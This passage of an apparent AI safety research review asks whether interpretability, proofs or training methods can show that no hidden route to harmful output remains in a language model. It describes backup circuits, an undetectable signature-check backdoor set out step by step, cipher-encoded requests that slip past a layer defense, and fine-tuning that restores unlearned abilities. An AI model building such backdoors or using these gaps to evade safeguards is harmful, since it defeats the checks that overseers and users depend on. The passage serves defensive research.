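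An exhaustive search may be unnecessary, since GPT-2's backups aren't perfectly interchangeable and most of them show up when tested one at a time. But no efficient method is likely to work on every network. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that many questions about circuits in multilayer perceptrons are intractable, meaning that no algorithm answers them efficiently in every case unless widely held conjectures in complexity theory are false. Many of these questions are also hard to answer approximately.

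Some weaker questions are easy to answer. Hadad and colleagues explain that one can find a circuit with at least one indispensable part using a number of tests that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. But finding one such circuit doesn't show how many others there are. The hardness results concern worst-case networks, and trained models may well be easier to analyze.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, shows how the search for a complete circuit went in a modified model of GPT-2's size. The task was to choose the right kind of closing bracket. Each round selected a circuit that was exact on the prompts used to find it, and then tested it once on new prompts:

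| Prompts used for the search | Correct on new prompts |
|---|---|
| 256 | 247 of 256 |
| 512 | 255 of 256 |
| 768 | 512 of 512 |

The last circuit was perfect, but it contained all 144 heads. The smaller circuits left out something that mattered on only a few inputs, so the omission would hardly have shown up in a test of average performance.

Somani found a backup route for closing quotation marks. The model still made 1,256 of 1,280 decisions correctly after Somani removed the two heads that seemed responsible. Removing the whole selected circuit reduced this to 710, not far above the 640 expected from guessing. The route existed before the later training, so the training didn't create it.

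Training can also move a function while someone is trying to locate it. In a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, Somani replaced attention heads with explicit programs and retrained the model. Plain retraining restored the behavior, but the model no longer needed the programs. When the training objective penalized this, the function moved to a later attention head. Somani had to replace that head as well before the programs became necessary. The experiment dealt with quotation marks and brackets, but Somani's problem resembles that of a defender who removes one representation and then has to deal with the next.

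### Guarding a complete cut

A defender doesn't need to list the routes if all of them pass through one place that the defender controls. Tanyel and Ayvaz define such places for pairs of inputs. A cut is a set of internal states that determines the output, given only what the two runs share, such as the weights and the position numbers. They call a cut complete if it is one of the following:

- All positions of one layer, in a model where each layer reads only the states of the layer before it. The two inputs must have the same length.
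- The last layer's state at the last position, which they call the readout.

As in the test by Qasim and colleagues, replacing the states at a complete cut with those from another run gives exactly the other run's output. Replacing only part of a layer does not guarantee this. In one test with Qwen2.5-0.5B, two movie reviews differed in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer only about half as far as patching the whole layer. A partial cut can also overshoot. In Pythia-410m, patching both words in one of two later layers moved the answer about 1.2 times as far as replacing the whole input.

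A complete cut divides the defender's claim in two. Let $h(x)$ be all the states at the cut, let $U$ be the layers above it, and let $G$ be some set of "safe" states. It is then enough to show that

$$h(x) \in G \ \text{ for every } x \in X \qquad\text{and}\qquad U(h) \notin H \ \text{ for every } h \in G$$

If the first half holds, no spare head or direction in the lower layers can matter, and if the second holds, none in the upper layers can. This simplifies the problem, because neither half requires a list of components. But each half is another claim about every member of a large set. Defense training enforces the first half on its training texts, and latent adversarial training searches for violations of the second among states near the ordinary ones.

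A defense can therefore cover every position of a layer and still fail. Suppose it adds a large vector $v$ at every position of layer 10, scaled by a learned signal $s(x)$ that the text is harmful:

$$h'(x) = h(x) + s(x)\,v$$

If a harmful request arrives in a cipher and $s(x)$ is zero, then $h'(x) = h(x)$ at every position, so the defense changes nothing even though the request had to pass through the guarded layer. If the upper layers still have their old weights, they do exactly what they did before the defense. The rerouted model of Le and colleagues had a similar gap for prompts with the password.

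The readout is a single state, which makes it look simpler to guard, but it determines only the next token, so the guarantee would have to hold again for each token of the answer. Many of those tokens would be harmless words on their own. Tanyel and Ayvaz ran no experiments on defenses, and they caution that their patching check doesn't show that a model is safe.

### Proving a claim about every input

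A mathematical proof can cover all inputs without running the model on each one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has a single attention head, which attends most to the largest number and copies it.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" describes a proof as a "pessimal ablation". A proof has to assume that the unexplained parts of the model take whatever values would most damage the claim, rather than replacing them with zeros or averages. A possible backup component should be treated this way, because the proof then remains valid whatever the unexplained parts do.

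The price is a weaker result. The more a proof relies on the explanation instead of running the model, the cheaper it becomes and the less accuracy it guarantees:

| Proof | Computer operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Split the model into its three paths and check each | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Also use the explanation of what the paths do | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

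The first proof takes about four million times as much compute as the second. But the second proof's guarantee of 95.31% accuracy allows errors on about 787,000 inputs, whereas these models fail on about 13,000. That is a good result for an average-case claim, but a safety claim can't allow any exceptions, because an attacker would look for them.

The gap widens as models get deeper. Gross and colleagues attribute it to errors without any known structure, for which a proof must assume the worst case. Suppose that 100 components each differ from their explanation by up to 0.1. The errors would typically add up to about 1 or less if they were independent and random in sign, but if nothing is known about them, the proof has to allow for a total of 10, which could exceed the score it was meant to bound.

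Later work has gone only a little further. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), compact proofs now exist for transformers that do modular addition and other group operations, and the main obstacle to proofs for larger models is that people write them by hand. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends guarantees from one input to a neighborhood around it, through up to four layers of a synthetic transformer. These guarantees don't cover changes to whole tokens, which are the only changes a person writing a prompt can make. Hadad and colleagues certify that a circuit agrees with the full network over a continuous region of inputs, but they tested this only on vision models.

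Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study the simpler networks, such as sparse autoencoders, that researchers use as readable stand-ins for a model's layers. They bound how far a stand-in can depart from the layer when words are swapped for synonyms. Retraining a stand-in for one layer of GPT-2 cut the bound by about 90%, but they could still guarantee only 2 or 3 of its 20 most active features a place in the top 20 after such swaps. They attribute much of this to GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token in 21% of tests that replaced one word with a synonym. Their verifiers don't yet scale to a whole model.

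Somani obtained a complete proof at GPT-2's scale after removing the model's normalization steps, replacing an attention head with a program, and retraining only that head's output. The resulting circuit for quotation marks has three connections, and a computer checked in 67 seconds that it decides correctly on all 1,280 listed prompts. The computer also checked that changing each number in the final state by up to 0.01 would not alter any decision. Somani reports that the circuit fails on an input outside the list. The backup route also remains in the model, since the proof covers only what this circuit does, not what else could do the same job.

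AI may remove the need to write proofs by hand. Ladner and Althoff already used AI tools to formalize their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. But compounding errors come from not knowing what parts of the model do, so faster proof-writing helps with them only if it also produces better explanations.

Such explanations have been hard to get. In *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks trained on small algorithmic tasks, Hilton (2026) reports that the largest network his group more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and that a serious effort to understand one with 432 parameters failed. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed at a full account of models' mechanisms. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, it now favors work likely to help AI safety within 18 months, partly because models do more of their reasoning without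 putting it into words and because their misbehavior needs investigating. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind.

Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, understanding most neurons would not give a defender the needed guarantee, because a proof has to assume the worst about the remaining neurons.

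### Routes that no efficient test can detect

Cryptography sets a harder limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, show how a malicious trainer could hide a backdoor in any classifier. The idea is to add a check for a digital signature:

1. The trainer keeps a secret signing key.
2. The modified classifier tests whether one part of the input is a valid signature for another part.
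3. If it is, the classifier gives the output the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves as before.

Finding an input on which the two versions differ would amount to forging a signature, which is infeasible for someone who can only query the classifier. Someone with the weights might notice the signature check. But for two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues build backdoors that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, are undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data.

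They also conclude that a classifier can be indistinguishable from one that resists small input changes, even though every one of its inputs has a small change that fools it. Any efficient test that reliably approved the robust classifier would approve the vulnerable one about as often. So for networks of these kinds, no efficient test can approve all the safe ones and reject all the unsafe ones.

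Proof may still be possible for some models. The result requires a trainer who deliberately builds the trap, and nothing in ordinary training would lead to a signature check. A developer who controls the training could also choose a model that is easy to prove things about. But a third party who receives finished weights from an untrustworthy source can't expect a general-purpose test to show whether any route is left.

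### Building a model without the route

Another possibility is to stop the route from forming. The reason to believe it is absent is then how the developer trained the model, not a later inspection.

The most direct way to show that no route is left is to filter the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text that could help with biological weapons and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what defenses added after training withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. By comparison, fine-tuning the RMU model on ten samples of ordinary biology text restored most of its score.

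However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, for example from a search tool, so the original claim is false for any class of inputs that includes such information. A more realistic claim would be that the model adds nothing dangerous to what the input already contains, but that is even harder to define.

Filtering also has limits that depend on the harm. A developer can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data, but a model that can write a polite email already has most of the skills needed to write a fraudulent one. A capable model may also infer some of the missing material from the science that remains.

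Filters make mistakes too, which is the problem that gradient routing addresses. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the developer decide which weights each piece of training text may change:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\; m(x) \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ is the step size, $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, and $m(x)$ is a mask that multiplies each weight's update. In the simplest version, the mask for dangerous text is 1 on a reserved part of the network and 0 elsewhere. After training, the developer deletes the reserved part.

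This differs from ablating an ordinary model, where any component could have learned from any text. Here the remaining weights were never updated on text labeled as dangerous, so they could have learned a backup only from unlabeled text or from general knowledge. Cloud and colleagues found that the reserved part also learns much of the dangerous material that was not labeled. One plausible reason is that once this part predicts such text well, little error is left for the other weights to learn from.

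*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested an improved version by removing knowledge of biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, it gave a better trade-off than data filtering between removing biology and keeping other knowledge. Restoring the biology took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after RMU, but this is less impressive than it sounds because RMU is easy to undo.

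Both methods require a developer to train the model again from the start. Distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing model's outputs, can avoid some of this training. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first took a model with an unwanted ability and trained it to imitate a model that had never seen the relevant material. Its outputs changed as intended, but a little fine-tuning brought the ability back, so even nearly perfect outputs are weak evidence about what the weights contain.

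They then trained a new model with random weights on the outputs of an unlearned model. The new model learned the behavior but not the hidden ability, as one would expect if the unlearned model's outputs never displayed it. A version that needs less computation starts from a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. Adding more noise requires more training but leaves less of the ability to recover. On synthetic language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting was as resistant to recovery as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining needed, and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

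The student can still learn anything that the unlearned model's outputs reveal, so distillation works only as well as the unlearning does on the distillation texts. Like the other two methods, distillation does not stop the model from using information in the prompt.

Somani's retraining method gives a narrower but exact guarantee that training creates no new bypass. It changes only weights whose contribution disappears when the program heads are removed, so without those heads the model behaves identically before and after training. In both cases, the model without the heads made the same 1,256 correct decisions. A defense built this way could rule out new routes around the trained part, but it would not remove existing ones.

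For data filtering, gradient routing and distillation, the evidence that a capability is gone is still that attempts to restore it failed or took a long time. These results are more convincing than a failed attack on an ordinary model because there is also a reason to expect failure, though its strength depends on the quality of the filter, the labels or the unlearned model that the method relies on.

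| Strategy | What it would establish | For which inputs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests with no successes | The rate of harmful output is below about $3/n$ | Inputs from the same distribution as the tests | $n$ runs |
| Estimates of rare outputs | An approximate rate, possibly far below $3/n$ | A precisely specified distribution | 65,536 runs per method in the small-model tests |
| Repeated co-ablation | No single remaining component grows in importance | The texts tested | One test per component per round, but $7.7 \times 10^{14}$ tests for all sets of ten heads in GPT-2 small |
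| Guarding a complete cut | No component can get around the guarded layer | Inputs on which the defense provably reacts | Two further proofs, one for each side of the cut |
| Compact proof | A minimum accuracy, whatever the unexplained parts do | All inputs to a toy task | A detailed explanation and a handwritten proof |
| Computer-checked circuit | A modified circuit decides correctly | 1,280 listed prompts | Rebuilding part of the model, then 67 seconds of checking |
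| Data filtering | The model never learned what the filter caught | Prompts that don't supply the material | Training from scratch |
| Gradient routing | Labeled text shaped only weights that are now gone | Prompts that don't supply the material | Training from scratch, with labels |
| Distillation after unlearning | The new model learned only what the unlearned model's outputs reveal | Prompts that don't supply the material | 60–80% of the computation for retraining, in synthetic tests |
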